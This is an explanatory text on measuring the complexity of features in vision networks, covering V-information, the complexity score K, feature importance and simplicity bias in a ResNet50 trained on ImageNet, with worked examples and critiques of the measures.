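The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss with the input:

H_V(z | x) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](z)

*V-information* is the difference between them, the amount by which the input improves the best available prediction:

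I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

For example, let z record whether a photograph shows whiskers, and suppose half of all photographs do. Without the photograph, the best prediction is 50% each way, with a loss of 1 bit. Suppose the best classifier in the family always assigns 90% probability to one answer, and that answer is correct 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.47 bits, so the photograph has 0.53 bits of V-information about whiskers. If the photographs are encrypted and no classifier in the family can decrypt them, the best prediction is still 50% each way, and the V-information is zero.

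Decrypting the photographs would raise the V-information from 0 to 0.53 bits, even though no computation on x can increase its Shannon mutual information with z (the data processing inequality). *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the two results are compatible because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Similarly, the layers of a vision network turn pixels, in which whiskers are hard to detect, into activations from which a linear probe can read them.

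The family of predictors must satisfy a condition called *optional ignorance*. If a predictor in the family can output a distribution, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution regardless of the input. A linear probe with an offset satisfies this, since setting all its weights to zero makes its output depend only on the offset. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative, because an observer can always disregard an unhelpful input. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

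V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is difficult to estimate for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove limits on how much an estimate from a finite sample can differ from the true value. For linear predictors with bounded weights, using four times as many images halves the limit. More flexible families of predictors need more data to reach the same limit.

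### The complexity score K

Fel and colleagues apply this idea to each layer of a network. To predict a feature from layer 5, they in effect allow the observer to run the first five layers and then a linear probe. If the probe works in an early layer, the feature takes little computation. The calculation works as follows:

1. Compute the feature's value z for each image in a set. They used 20,000 images from ImageNet's validation set.
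2. Record the activations of each layer for the same images.
3. For each layer, find the linear probe that best predicts z from the activations.
4. Convert the probe's error into V-information.
5. Average the V-information over the layers and subtract the result from 1.

If the network has n layers and f_ℓ(x) is the activation of layer ℓ for image x, the *complexity score* is

K = 1 − (1/n) × (sum over the n layers of I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z))

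A high K means that the feature becomes readable late, and a low K means that it is readable through most of the network. (The sentence after the formula in the paper has these meanings the wrong way round. The paper's appendix and results use the meanings given here.)

The formula doesn't specify what the probe reads from a layer. ResNet50's first stage produces 802,816 numbers per image. A probe on all of them would have far more weights than there are images, so it could fit almost any feature perfectly on those 20,000 images and would have to be tested on others. Averaging each channel over all positions leaves only 256 numbers but discards information about location, so a feature for sky at the top of an image would seem harder to read from the layer than it is.

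### The closed form for linear probes

For the probes that Fel and colleagues use, V-information has a simple formula, which Xu and colleagues had already derived. Each predictor outputs a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ² of 1/2. The distribution is centred on a linear prediction ψ(a) when the predictor is given an activation a, and on a constant μ when it is given no input.

**Step 1.** A normal distribution with centre m gives the value z the probability density

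p(z) = exp(−(z − m)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

**Step 2.** Since σ² = 1/2, the term 2σ² equals 1. Taking −log of the density gives the loss:

−log p(z) = (z − m)² + ½ log π.

The loss is therefore the squared error plus a constant.

**Step 3.** Without the activation, the constant with the lowest average squared error is the mean of z, and the average squared distance from the mean is the variance. So

H_V(z) = Var(z) + ½ log π.

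**Step 4.** With the activation, let E be the lowest average squared error of any linear probe. Then

H_V(z | a) = E + ½ log π.

**Step 5.** Subtracting the second entropy from the first removes the constant:

I_V(a → z) = Var(z) − E.

**Step 6.** Taking out the factor Var(z) leaves the definition of R²:

I_V(a → z) = Var(z) × (1 − E / Var(z)) = Var(z) × R².

The score is K = 1 − Var(z) × (average R² over the layers). Computing it requires fitting only one linear regression per layer.

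Fixing σ² at 1/2 prevents any layer from contributing more than Var(z). If the predictors could also choose their variance, a more accurate probe would output a narrower bell curve, and the V-information would be −½ log(1 − R²). This is 0.05 for an R² of 0.1, 1.15 for an R² of 0.9, and infinite for an R² of 1, so a single layer with a perfect probe would make the average infinite.

Fel and colleagues note that K isn't strictly bounded, and that they subtract the average from 1 only to make the scores easier to plot. The values they found were between 0 and 1. K must lie in this range if Var(z) is exactly 1, but otherwise the feature's variance also affects its score.

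### An example with four layers

Suppose a network has four layers and both features have a variance of 1. The table shows the R² of the best probe in each layer.

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| whiskers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A probe can read most of the sky feature from the first layer, so its complexity K is close to zero. The whisker feature is almost unreadable until the last layer, but its K is still well below 1 because the perfect probe in that layer contributes a quarter of the average. K can't exceed 0.75 for any feature that is perfectly readable in the last of four layers. If there were 16 layers, the limit would be 0.94.

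The score also depends on which layers the researcher probes. If they probed only layers 2 and 4, the sky feature would still score 0.05, but the whisker feature would drop from 0.65 to 0.45. Features are therefore safest to compare when their scores come from the same layers of the same network.

Different patterns can also produce the same score. A feature with an R² of 0.35 in every layer would have a K of 0.65, just like the whisker feature, even though it never becomes more readable. This is unlikely for a feature from the penultimate layer, which should be highly readable in that layer. Its R² there may still be below 1, because the study computes features by non-negative least squares, which isn't a linear operation.

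### The linear-readability assumption

A feature's complexity should depend on how much computation it requires, but K measures when the feature becomes readable to a linear probe in this particular network. The two are the same only if each layer makes the feature as readable to the probe as any layer at that depth could. Fel and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable because a classifier gradually transforms its images until a linear step can separate the classes.

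That argument is strongest for the last layer, which feeds directly into the linear step. Training rewards earlier layers only for being useful to the layers after them. For example, an early layer might detect fur and thin lines separately because many later features use them separately. The network might not combine them into a whisker feature until ten layers later, even though it could have done so in the next layer.

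If a layer breaks the assumption, K is too high. A layer's probe can do no better than the best possible probe at that depth, so it can only underestimate the V-information. Because K is 1 minus the V-information, an underestimate raises K. Suppose a better arrangement of the same four layers would allow R² values of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for whiskers. The whisker feature's complexity would then be 0.43 under the ideal definition, compared with the 0.65 measured from the network's actual layers.

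Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption clearly fails early in training, when some features could have simpler representations than the network gives them. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) gives related evidence from SAEs trained on the class token at each layer and at many points during training. To follow a feature across all other layers and times, Järve and colleagues applied the original SAE to the new activations and also searched a newly trained SAE for the best match. They scored each comparison by how similarly the two features ranked the images, and kept the higher score.

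The layer where a feature was most detectable changed mostly early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a deeper one. If layer 4 eventually provides a feature that only layer 8 provided before, then four layers were always enough to compute it, and a K measured before the move would have been too high. However, the matches are only correlations, so the feature in layer 4 may be a simpler one that ranks the images in a similar way.

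Readability may also fall with depth. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether linear probes could tell objects from their backgrounds. In most of the networks, the probes did best in the middle layers, and in some they did worse again towards the end. Fel and colleagues describe the layers as a series of predictive families, each containing the one before. This holds only if later layers preserve everything that earlier layers made readable. If they don't, K can still be computed, but it does not distinguish a feature that disappears late from one that appears late.

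### When a probe reads something else

K can also understate a feature's complexity, because a probe may rely on something merely correlated with the feature. If most boats in the images are on open water, a probe in the first layer could predict a boat feature fairly well from the amount of blue. The resulting V-information would be correct for those images, but it wouldn't mean the first layer had begun to compute anything about boats.

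This problem appeared in the figure-ground study. Probes in early layers did better than chance on natural photographs, but only about as well as chance on artificial images designed to isolate particular cues, such as whether a shape bulges outwards. The study concludes that the early probes had used features only superficially correlated with the division between object and background.

K may therefore overestimate or underestimate the computation a feature requires. To check for misleading correlations, a researcher could train the probes on ordinary photographs and test them on images where the usual associations don't hold, such as boats on trailers. If R² falls sharply in the early layers but not in the late ones, the original K was too low.

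### Complexity as a lack of redundancy

*Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) defines "feature complexity" as the number of features in a layer that don't duplicate each other. The features are neurons, and the measure gives one number per layer instead of one per feature.

One definition of duplication between neurons uses *category theory*, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here, the objects are the shapes of the network's layers, and the arrows are the types of operation that connect them, such as convolution. A trained network is a *functor*, a mapping that replaces each type of operation with a specific one, including its weights. A *natural transformation* changes one functor into another consistently across all the layers. Two neurons are equivalent if swapping them is a natural transformation from the network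 to itself. A layer's complexity is the size of its largest set of neurons in which no two are equivalent.

Exact duplicates are rare in real networks, so Chen and colleagues count approximate ones with a method called *iterative feature merging*:

1. For every pair of neurons in a layer, add the squared difference between their incoming weights to the squared difference between their outgoing weights. The result is the distance between the two neurons.
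2. Merge the closest pair by adding their incoming weights and averaging their outgoing weights.
3. Repeat until the smallest distance is more than β times the largest, where β is a number that the researcher chooses.
4. Count the neurons that remain.

To see why merging works, suppose two neurons each have the value 3 for an image and pass it on with a weight of 0.5. Together they contribute 3. The merged neuron has doubled incoming weights, so its value is 6, and with an outgoing weight of 0.5 it also contributes 3.

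In a VGG16 convolutional network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, merging reduced the number of weights to 23% of the original, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet, a much harder task, merging could remove only about 5% of the weights in VGG networks and 10% in ResNet50. Some of the duplicates may not be shared features. The smallest distance between two neurons in VGG16's last convolutional layer was about 0.000000000000002, and two neurons that start from different random weights are unlikely to become so similar unless training has shrunk both to almost nothing.

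In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the number of distinct neurons rose over the first layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. The rise may partly reflect the networks' design, since their early layers have fewer neurons, which limits how many can be distinct. The number also depends on β.

Fel and colleagues report that K correlates strongly with this measure, but the experiment they describe measures redundancy differently. They hide 10%, 50% or 90% of a layer's neurons and check how closely the remaining ones still match the feature. This tests whether a feature is spread over many neurons, whereas Chen and colleagues count how many neurons are distinct. A feature spread evenly over 100 different neurons would still be matched closely with half of them hidden, even if none were duplicates.

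### Complexity of the images that activate a neuron

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues measured the complexity of the images that activate neurons most strongly in *From Colors to Classes* (2025). They studied four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training: CLIP, DINOv2, one trained on class labels, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. In each of the 12 blocks, they took the five images that most activated each of the 768 output neurons of the last MLP layer.

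They scored these images with ICNet, a network trained on the 9,600 images in IC9600 to predict how complex people will find an image. *DReX* (2025) says that 17 people rated the collection, and *Image Complexity-Aware Adaptive Retrieval for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.949 between ICNet's predictions and the human ratings. ICNet scores every pixel, and Dorszewski and colleagues averaged the pixel scores to give each image a score between 0 and 1. They then averaged the image scores over all the neurons in each layer.

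They also labelled the neurons automatically. A program used CLIP to compare each neuron's most activating images with a list of 20,000 common English words and chose the word that fitted best. They kept only labels with an above-average match for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer. The results by layer were:

| Layers | Complexity of the images | Different labels per layer | Common types of label |
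|---|---|---|---|
| Early | lowest in most networks | fewer than 100 | colours |
| Middle | rising, with a peak in DINOv2 | rising in most networks | textures and materials |
| Late | highest in most networks | about twice as many as in early layers | objects, animals and plants |

In the first layer of the transformer trained on class labels, 19 neurons had the label "green". In late layers, most labels appeared only once or twice. DINOv2 was the main exception. Its image complexity fell slightly after the middle layers and rose again in the last layer. Its number of different labels fell slightly over the early layers, then rose sharply at the end.

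The design of a vision transformer doesn't force this order, because self-attention can combine information from the whole image in the first layer. The progression is therefore evidence of an effect of training. However, the image scores and the labels both depend on the images that activate each neuron most, so if those images are misleading, both results will be too. The method also assumes that one label can describe a neuron, which isn't true of polysemantic neurons. Dorszewski and colleagues tried to exclude these from the label counts by requiring a good match.

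### When the measures disagree

A feature's measured complexity can depend on whether we use K, the count of distinct neurons or the complexity of the top images, even when all three measurements are accurate. Suppose each of the following three features corresponds to a neuron, or to a group of identical neurons, in the same layer.

| Feature | K | Complexity of top images | Distinct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
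| blue sky, in 20 identical neurons | low | low | 1 |
| dense foliage, recognisable by colour and fine texture | low | high | 1 |
| whiskers, mostly in portraits against a plain wall | high | low | 1 |

People would probably rate a photograph full of foliage as complex because of its detail, but a probe could detect the foliage early in the network from colour and texture. Whiskers take more computation to detect, even though a portrait showing them against a plain wall looks simple. ICNet scores the whole image, including the parts to which the neuron doesn't respond. The number of distinct neurons depends only on duplication, not on the complexity of what they detect. A layer could therefore have many distinct neurons that all detect simple things, or a few that detect complicated ones.

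The measures are more likely to agree on averages over whole layers. Later layers can perform more computation, and if they use it to detect objects, their features' top images will often contain objects. The measures could still rank individual features differently, and neither Fel and colleagues nor Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether they do.

Sorting features into human categories is another way to measure complexity, but it can also disagree with K. Fel and colleagues found that a group of curve features was among the most complex in ResNet50, yet InceptionV1 and an ordinary vision transformer both have curve detectors in their early layers. The networks differ, and the features may too. An early detector responds to a small piece of curve at a particular angle, while a feature from the penultimate layer may respond to the curved outline of a whole object.

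*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* has a clearer example from the first layer of the same vision transformer. One feature there responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the grid of patches, but not to the same corners when they are split between patches. A feature that detected such corners anywhere would need information from several patches, and so probably more layers, but a person might label both features "corner".

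## What did complexity scores reveal about an ImageNet network?

For their complexity study, Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet50 themselves, which let them follow its features throughout training. They trained it for 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, by ten at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The finished network classified 78.9% of the validation images correctly, which is close to the accuracy other researchers report for this design.

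The dictionary describes the network's last stage. With 49 positions per image, the 1.2 million training images gave about 58 million vectors. The researchers used NMF to learn 10,000 atoms from these vectors, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. When they replaced the activations with reconstructions, the network made the same prediction over 99% of the time, so the dictionary keeps nearly everything the final linear step uses. This doesn't show that the atoms are the right units, since the 2,048 neurons would reach 100% on the same test.

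They then used 20,000 validation images to compute K, which is high for features that become readable late in the network. All their findings concern the features of one layer, and almost all concern one network.

### From blue sky to whiskers

10,000 features are too many to inspect one by one, so Fel and colleagues used k-means to group the atoms into 150 clusters and averaged K within each cluster. They picked 30 clusters ranging from simple to complex and examined them using synthetic images that maximise the features' activation.

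| Complexity | What the clusters seem to detect |
|---|---|
| Low | sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | low-resolution images, parts of people, trademarks |
| High | ears, curves, insect legs, whiskers |

The features for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. These body parts are long and thin, and earlier research had found that networks have trouble tracing paths and picking out filaments. The features for people are surprising because ImageNet has no class for people.

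The names in the table are the researchers' interpretations of the images. A cluster's average can hide a mixture of simple and complex features. Because the researchers picked the 30 clusters to span the range, the table doesn't show what share of the 10,000 features is simple.

Fel and colleagues relate the high complexity scores of structured features such as ears to reports that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenged those reports. Earlier tests measured which cue determined a network's answer when cues conflicted. The newer study suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Ears and whiskers are local shapes, so the network may depend on them even though they are hard to compute.

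Dictionary atoms that point in similar directions also tend to have similar complexity scores. The features for animals are more complex than most, and the researchers suggest that telling similar animals apart requires precise detectors. Features for grass, waves and poor image quality are simpler and form a region that belongs to no particular group of classes.

They also gave each atom a Hoyer score, which is 1 if all its weight lies on a single neuron. Unlike the atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary described earlier, some atoms in ResNet50's dictionary scored close to 1, so they are nearly the same as individual neurons, as one might expect in a layer with a privileged basis. Others were spread over many neurons. An atom's Hoyer score had no clear relationship to its complexity.

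### How features reach the last layer

The output of each ResNet50 block has two terms:

output = input + g(input)

The first term is the residual connection, and the second is the main branch. For the 100 most complex and the 100 simplest features, Fel and colleagues measured how closely each term at every block matched the final feature.

Their measure was *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two tables of how similar every pair of images is. One table is calculated from the activations in one of the two terms, and the other from the feature's values. CKA is 1 if the tables agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

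For the simple features, the residual connection carried nearly all the information from about the third block on. For the complex ones, the match improved gradually in both the residual connection and the main branch. The researchers say residual connections "teleport" simple features to the last layer.

Some of this follows from the choice of features, because a low K means a linear probe can read the feature in most layers. The comparison also shows that later blocks mostly pass a simple feature on instead of recomputing it.

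CKA isn't an ideal measure of whether a layer contains a feature, because it compares one feature with the whole activation. Suppose an activation consists of 100 unrelated quantities with equal variance, and the feature is one of them. A linear probe could read the feature perfectly, but its CKA with the activation would be only 0.1. A rising CKA may therefore mean that a feature takes up more of the activation without becoming easier to read.

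Fel and colleagues repeated the analysis with V-information, which avoids this problem. They used a different ResNet50, from the Keras software library, and learned a new dictionary from the validation images. The main branch held much of the information about simple features in the early blocks and less in later ones, while information about complex features built up in both terms. The general pattern was the same with the new network, dictionary and measure.

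### When features appear during training

To find out when the network learned each feature, the researchers kept the feature's values from the finished network and tried to predict them from the penultimate layer at earlier epochs. Their *time to decode* resembles K, with the e epochs in place of the layers:

Λ = 1 − (1/e) × (sum over the epochs of the V-information about z in the penultimate layer)

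Λ is higher for a feature that a linear probe can read only near the end of training than for one it can read from the first few epochs onwards.

The correlation between K and Λ was close to 0.5, so features that appear late in the network also tend to appear late in training. There are many exceptions, because each score accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other. Part of the correlation may come from the formulas. Both scores multiply R² by the feature's variance, so a feature with low variance would get a high value on both.

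Järve and colleagues found a related progression in a small vision transformer trained for 300 epochs. Features that respond mainly to one ImageNet class made up 70 of the 825 active SAE features after the first epoch and 461 of 1,406 at the end. Both results fit the idea that networks learn general features first, although responding to a single class isn't the same as having a high K.

### How much a feature contributes to a prediction

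A feature that the network can compute may still have little effect on its output. Measuring the effect is easy in the penultimate layer, because a class score splits into contributions from the atoms, as the probe scores for DINOv2 did. If w is the list of weights for the class and d_i is atom i, then

class score = a·w ≈ sum over the features of z_i × (d_i·w).

*Importance* is the average size of a feature's contribution for the class that the network predicts:

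Γ_i = average over images of |z_i × (d_i·w)|

The general formula uses the derivative of the class score with respect to z_i instead of d_i·w, but the two are equal in a linear step. Setting the feature to zero in the reconstruction would change the score by exactly this contribution. In an earlier layer, the effect would depend on all the later layers.

Importance uses an absolute value, so a feature can be important by lowering a class score. Fel and colleagues found that most of these inhibitory features are simple.

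A feature's importance combines how strong its effect is with how often it occurs. In this invented example, the dot products are the same for every image.

| Feature | Dot product | Coefficient when present | Share of images | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 0.20 |
| water | −0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |
| whiskers | 3 | 2 | 2% | 0.12 |

When whiskers are present, they change the score by 6 points, twelve times as much as grass does, but they rank last because they are rare.

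### The link between complexity and importance

At epoch 90, ResNet50's more complex features were generally less important, and its most important features were mostly simple. This relationship was absent at the end of epoch 1, when important features spanned the whole range of complexity. The researchers show both results as scatter plots and don't give a correlation coefficient.

They interpret the result at epoch 90 as a *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features or functions. This bias can lead to *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to accompany the right answer, such as water behind a seabird, and fails when the cue is missing.

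Part of the relationship may come from how often features occur. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that common features will tend to be more important, and sky and grass probably appear in more photographs than insect legs do. But frequency alone wouldn't explain why the relationship was absent at epoch 1, unless the simple features also became more common relative to the complex ones during training.

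Controlled experiments give another reason for caution. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses results from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). (Andrew Lampinen and Katherine Hermann worked on both this research and the ResNet50 study.) In one experiment, a small network learned to output two properties of its input independently, one an easy linear function of the input and the other a hard nonlinear one. The network output both correctly on new inputs, but in its penultimate layer the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

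The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first, so learning order was part of the cause. The gap also depended on how common a property was in the data. Another cause was that a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways that leave different traces in the activations, which spreads the property over more directions.

The contribution of a complex feature in ResNet50 could likewise be spread over ten atoms. Each atom would then seem unimportant, even if the network relied on the whole feature as much as on grass. The importance scores are therefore good evidence that individual complex atoms contribute little, but weaker evidence that the network makes little use of complex properties.

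### Do important features become simpler?

Fel and colleagues also learned a new dictionary of 10,000 features at every epoch and computed the complexity and importance of each feature. Average complexity rose quickly at first and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% of features it fell during training. They compare this to sedimentation. In their account, the network gradually moves the features it uses most into earlier layers, where later layers can build on them.

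The explanation for the observed fall in average complexity is an interpretation. Each epoch has its own dictionary, so the 100 most important features at epoch 20 may differ from those at epoch 90. If a simpler sky feature replaced an ear feature in the top 100, average complexity would fall even though the network computed both features exactly as before. Researchers would have to track individual features across epochs to distinguish this from features actually becoming simpler.

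Järve and colleagues tracked individual features in their vision transformer and found that more moved towards the input than away from it. From any starting point, at most 4% of features moved deeper by more than a layer. The strongest average drift towards the input was about 2.5 layers. They consider this consistent with the ResNet50 result. But the study didn't measure the features' importance, so it can't show whether the features a network uses most are the ones that move.

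### The comparison with a Levin machine

Fel and colleagues take the interpretation further by comparing the network to a search procedure that Leonid Levin proposed. *Levin complexity* scores a program by its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time:

Levin complexity = minimum over programs of (length + log₂ of the number of steps)

A 100-bit program that runs for about a million (2²⁰) steps scores 100 + 20 = 120. A 110-bit program that runs for 32 (2⁵) steps scores 110 + 5 = 115, which is better despite the program being longer. *Levin search* looks for low-scoring programs by starting with the shortest ones, adding longer ones over time and running all of them in parallel, one step at a time. It stops when one of them produces the required output.

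According to the comparison, training a network resembles this search because it finds shorter computations for the features that matter most. The resemblance is loose, since Levin search tries many programs and has no reason to continue once one works. Training repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights, and in ResNet50 it seems to go on shortening computations that already work. K also measures only how early a linear probe can read a feature, which is closer to running time than to program length, and nobody measured the latter.

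Important features may have become simpler because of how the network was trained. The researchers caution that the learning-rate schedule and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could affect how complexity changes. They studied only one schedule, so they can't say whether important features would become simpler under another.

### What the complex features are for

Complex features individually contribute very little to the network's performance, but they matter as a group. When Fel and colleagues progressively removed features, starting with the most complex, performance dropped noticeably. They call the complex features "support features".

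This is arithmetically plausible. If 100 simple features contribute 0.2 points each and 5,000 complex ones contribute 0.01 each, the simple ones total 20 points and the complex ones 50. The researchers also mention earlier work on pruning, where removing seemingly unimportant parts of a network mainly hurt its accuracy on rare items. A natural control would be to remove the same number of randomly chosen features with the same total importance. If that did the same damage, the drop would have more to do with the number of features than with their complexity.

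Complex features were also less redundant. When the researchers hid some of the neurons, the remaining ones matched complex features less well than they matched simple ones. They conclude that complex features depend on specific neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the Hoyer scores, which showed no clear link between complexity and how many neurons an atom uses. One possible explanation is that simple features correlate with more other features. For example, even with the neurons for sky hidden, those for sea, birds and aircraft may indicate fairly well whether sky is present.

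In the last test, the researchers added random noise to 2,000 images at three strengths, with 100 noise samples at each strength, and measured how much each feature's value varied. Complex features varied more. This could help explain simplicity bias, since training a network to withstand noise would then favour simple features. They see this as support for earlier theoretical work suggesting that training for robustness may encourage shortcuts.

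### Results from other networks

There appears to be no full replication on another large network. In a blog post about the study, Caren Dib, Jean Paul Saba and Romain Wang tried a small replication with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, which they trained for five epochs on CIFAR-10. Clusters of features for planes, cars and sky had low complexity, while those for deer and horses had high complexity. The correlation between complexity and importance was slightly negative, but they don't report its value. They estimated importance with a separate classifier trained on the features, so their measure differs from Γ. The result is in the expected direction but adds little evidence.

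Both Dorszewski and colleagues and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that features in vision transformers progress from colours to objects. This supports the more general finding that simple features come first. Neither study tested whether the simple features are more important.

### Simplicity bias beyond single features

Most research on simplicity bias doesn't use dictionaries. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the correct label, but the networks based their predictions entirely on the digit, and changing the photograph had no effect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and reports that networks generally do use the photograph, if a network's top-ranked components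 are taken as its most important features. So whether networks appear to ignore the more complex feature entirely may depend on how researchers look for features.

"Simple" also has several meanings in this literature, which *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out are not equivalent. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, define it by the level of detail in an image to which a network responds. They measure it as follows:

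1. Take two photographs from different classes and separate each into coarse, medium and fine detail.
2. Gradually replace the coarse detail of one photograph with that of the other, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. Add up the changes in the class score along the way, and divide by the size of the change to the image.
4. Do the same for fine detail, and divide the coarse result by the fine one.

A high ratio means the network responds more to coarse detail, which counts as a stronger simplicity bias. Chang and colleagues measured the ratio in three versions of CLIP, two with ResNets as image encoders and one with a vision transformer. They also adjusted it by replacing ReLU with a smoother function in the ResNets and rescaling the weights of the normalisation layers in the transformer. The table shows the ResNet-50 version after further training on CIFAR-10.

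| | Ordinary ReLU | Smoother function |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity | 1.59 | 2.39 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a shifted test set | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| Average accuracy with snow, blur and seven other corruptions | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD, an adversarial attack | 41.2% | 26.6% |

A stronger bias helped on the shifted test set but made the network much easier to fool with PGD, which searches for small pixel changes that cause mistakes. A milder adjustment raised average accuracy on the corrupted images to 81.3%. The transformer did best on wildlife camera photographs with a bias slightly weaker than its original one. The best bias strength therefore depends on the task and the network.

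These results describe the behaviour of whole networks, and the ratio could rank features differently from K. Lines and watermarks are among the simplest features in ResNet50, although their sharp edges give them fine detail.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to explain why the bias exists. They use description length, the measure that other researchers have used to choose the size of a dictionary. Here, it is the number of bits needed to describe a rule for labelling images and then to correct the rule's predictions:

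total cost = bits for the rule + N × bits per label,

where N is the number of training images. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits plus 0.8 bits per label, and a more accurate one based on shape takes 5,000 bits plus 0.2 per label. With 1,000 images, colour is cheaper, at 1,000 bits compared with 5,200. With 20,000 images, shape is cheaper, at 9,000 bits compared with 16,200. The switch comes at 8,000 images. If networks learn the cheapest rule, they should rely on simple features when data is scarce and on complex ones when enough data is available to justify the cost.

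To estimate the complexity of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger sets of images in which only one feature was informative. They then added up how much worse each network's predictions were than those of the final network. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

One test of the theory used coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether the digit was 5 or more. In one set-up, colour matched the label in 75% of images and shape matched it in all of them. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

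In another set-up, shape predicted the correct label only 85% of the time. The meaning of the colours was reversed in half of the images, and a pattern at the edge of each image indicated which meaning applied. A network could label every image correctly by memorising 100 of these patterns. Networks again switched to the more complex solution as the data grew, but this time the switch made them less reliable, because the patterns would be useless in a new setting. With an intermediate amount of data, simplicity bias kept them relying mostly on shape rather than on this complicated shortcut.

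Across many variations of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is impressive, but the networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, and the theory assumes each rule uses a separate set of features. Real networks combine features, and even in these experiments the switches were gradual.

The theory also concerns the number of different training images, while the ResNet50 study followed one network through 90 passes over the same images. The theory could explain why a network trained on a limited dataset favours simple features, but it doesn't directly explain why the ResNet50 learned its complex features later or why its most important features became simpler.

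## How much do complexity scores depend on how features were defined?

The complexity score K is one minus the average, over layers, of a feature's variance times the R² of a linear probe. Both the variance and the R² are calculated from the feature's values, one per image, which a dictionary method produces. A different method, setting or random seed gives different values, so K can change while the network stays the same. Much of this dependence follows from the formula alone. Researchers have measured very little of it for K itself, although some have measured it for related quantities.

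### The scale of the code

In the four-layer example, the sky feature had a variance of 1 and an average R² of 0.95, so its K was 0.05. Suppose the sky atom were twice as long. Every sky coefficient would be half as large, and the reconstructions would be identical. But halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so K would be

1 − 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Sky would rank as more complex than whiskers, which scored 0.65, even though the probes decode it as well as before. Importance doesn't have this problem, because a feature's contribution to a class score is its coefficient times the atom's dot product with the class weights. Doubling the atom doubles the dot product, which offsets the smaller coefficient.

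Dividing each feature's values by their standard deviation removes the problem because every variance is then 1, and K is one minus the average R². Sharma dealt with a similar issue when training an SAE on aircraft images. The activations were centred but not rescaled, so Sharma reported the share of variance explained instead of the squared error, which depends on scale.

It isn't clear whether Fel and colleagues standardised their codes. They write that the variance is typically around 1 because the input data are centred and scaled, and because residual connections and batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel) tend to preserve that scale in deeper layers. But this reasoning is about images and activations, whereas a feature is a coefficient in a dictionary. Its variance also depends on how often the feature occurs and on the length of its atom, which ordinary NMF leaves free.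 Their scores all fell between 0 and 1, which would happen with standardised codes or with any codes whose variances were below 1.

### Rare features

If a feature has the value s in a share p of images and 0 in the rest, its variance is s² × p × (1 − p). Rare features therefore tend to have low variance. They also tend to have low importance, because importance is averaged over all images. The table uses the three invented features from the discussion of importance, on the assumption that probes read all of them equally well, with an average R² of 0.9.

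| Feature | Share of images | Variance | K | K with standardised codes | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 40% | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| water | 30% | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| whiskers | 2% | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Without standardisation, importance falls as complexity rises across the three features, although all three are equally easy to read. Prevalence alone could therefore produce the link Fel and colleagues found between higher complexity and lower importance.

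This worry is realistic for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A random sample of 20,000 images contains about 20 per class. A feature that has the value 1 in one class and 0 elsewhere would have a variance of about 0.001 and a K of at least 0.999, no matter how early the network computes it.

Variance seems unlikely to account for the whole result, because the researchers found no such link at epoch 1. Features presumably differed in prevalence then too, so the same formula should have produced the same link.

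Fel and colleagues note that prevalence could be a factor in sedimentation, the fall in the complexity of the most important features during training, because these features may also be the more frequent ones. With unstandardised codes, a rise in prevalence could lower K. If a feature with the value 1 spreads from 10% of images to 40%, its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24. At an average R² of 0.9, K then falls from 0.92 to 0.78, so the feature seems simpler even though it has not moved to an earlier layer.

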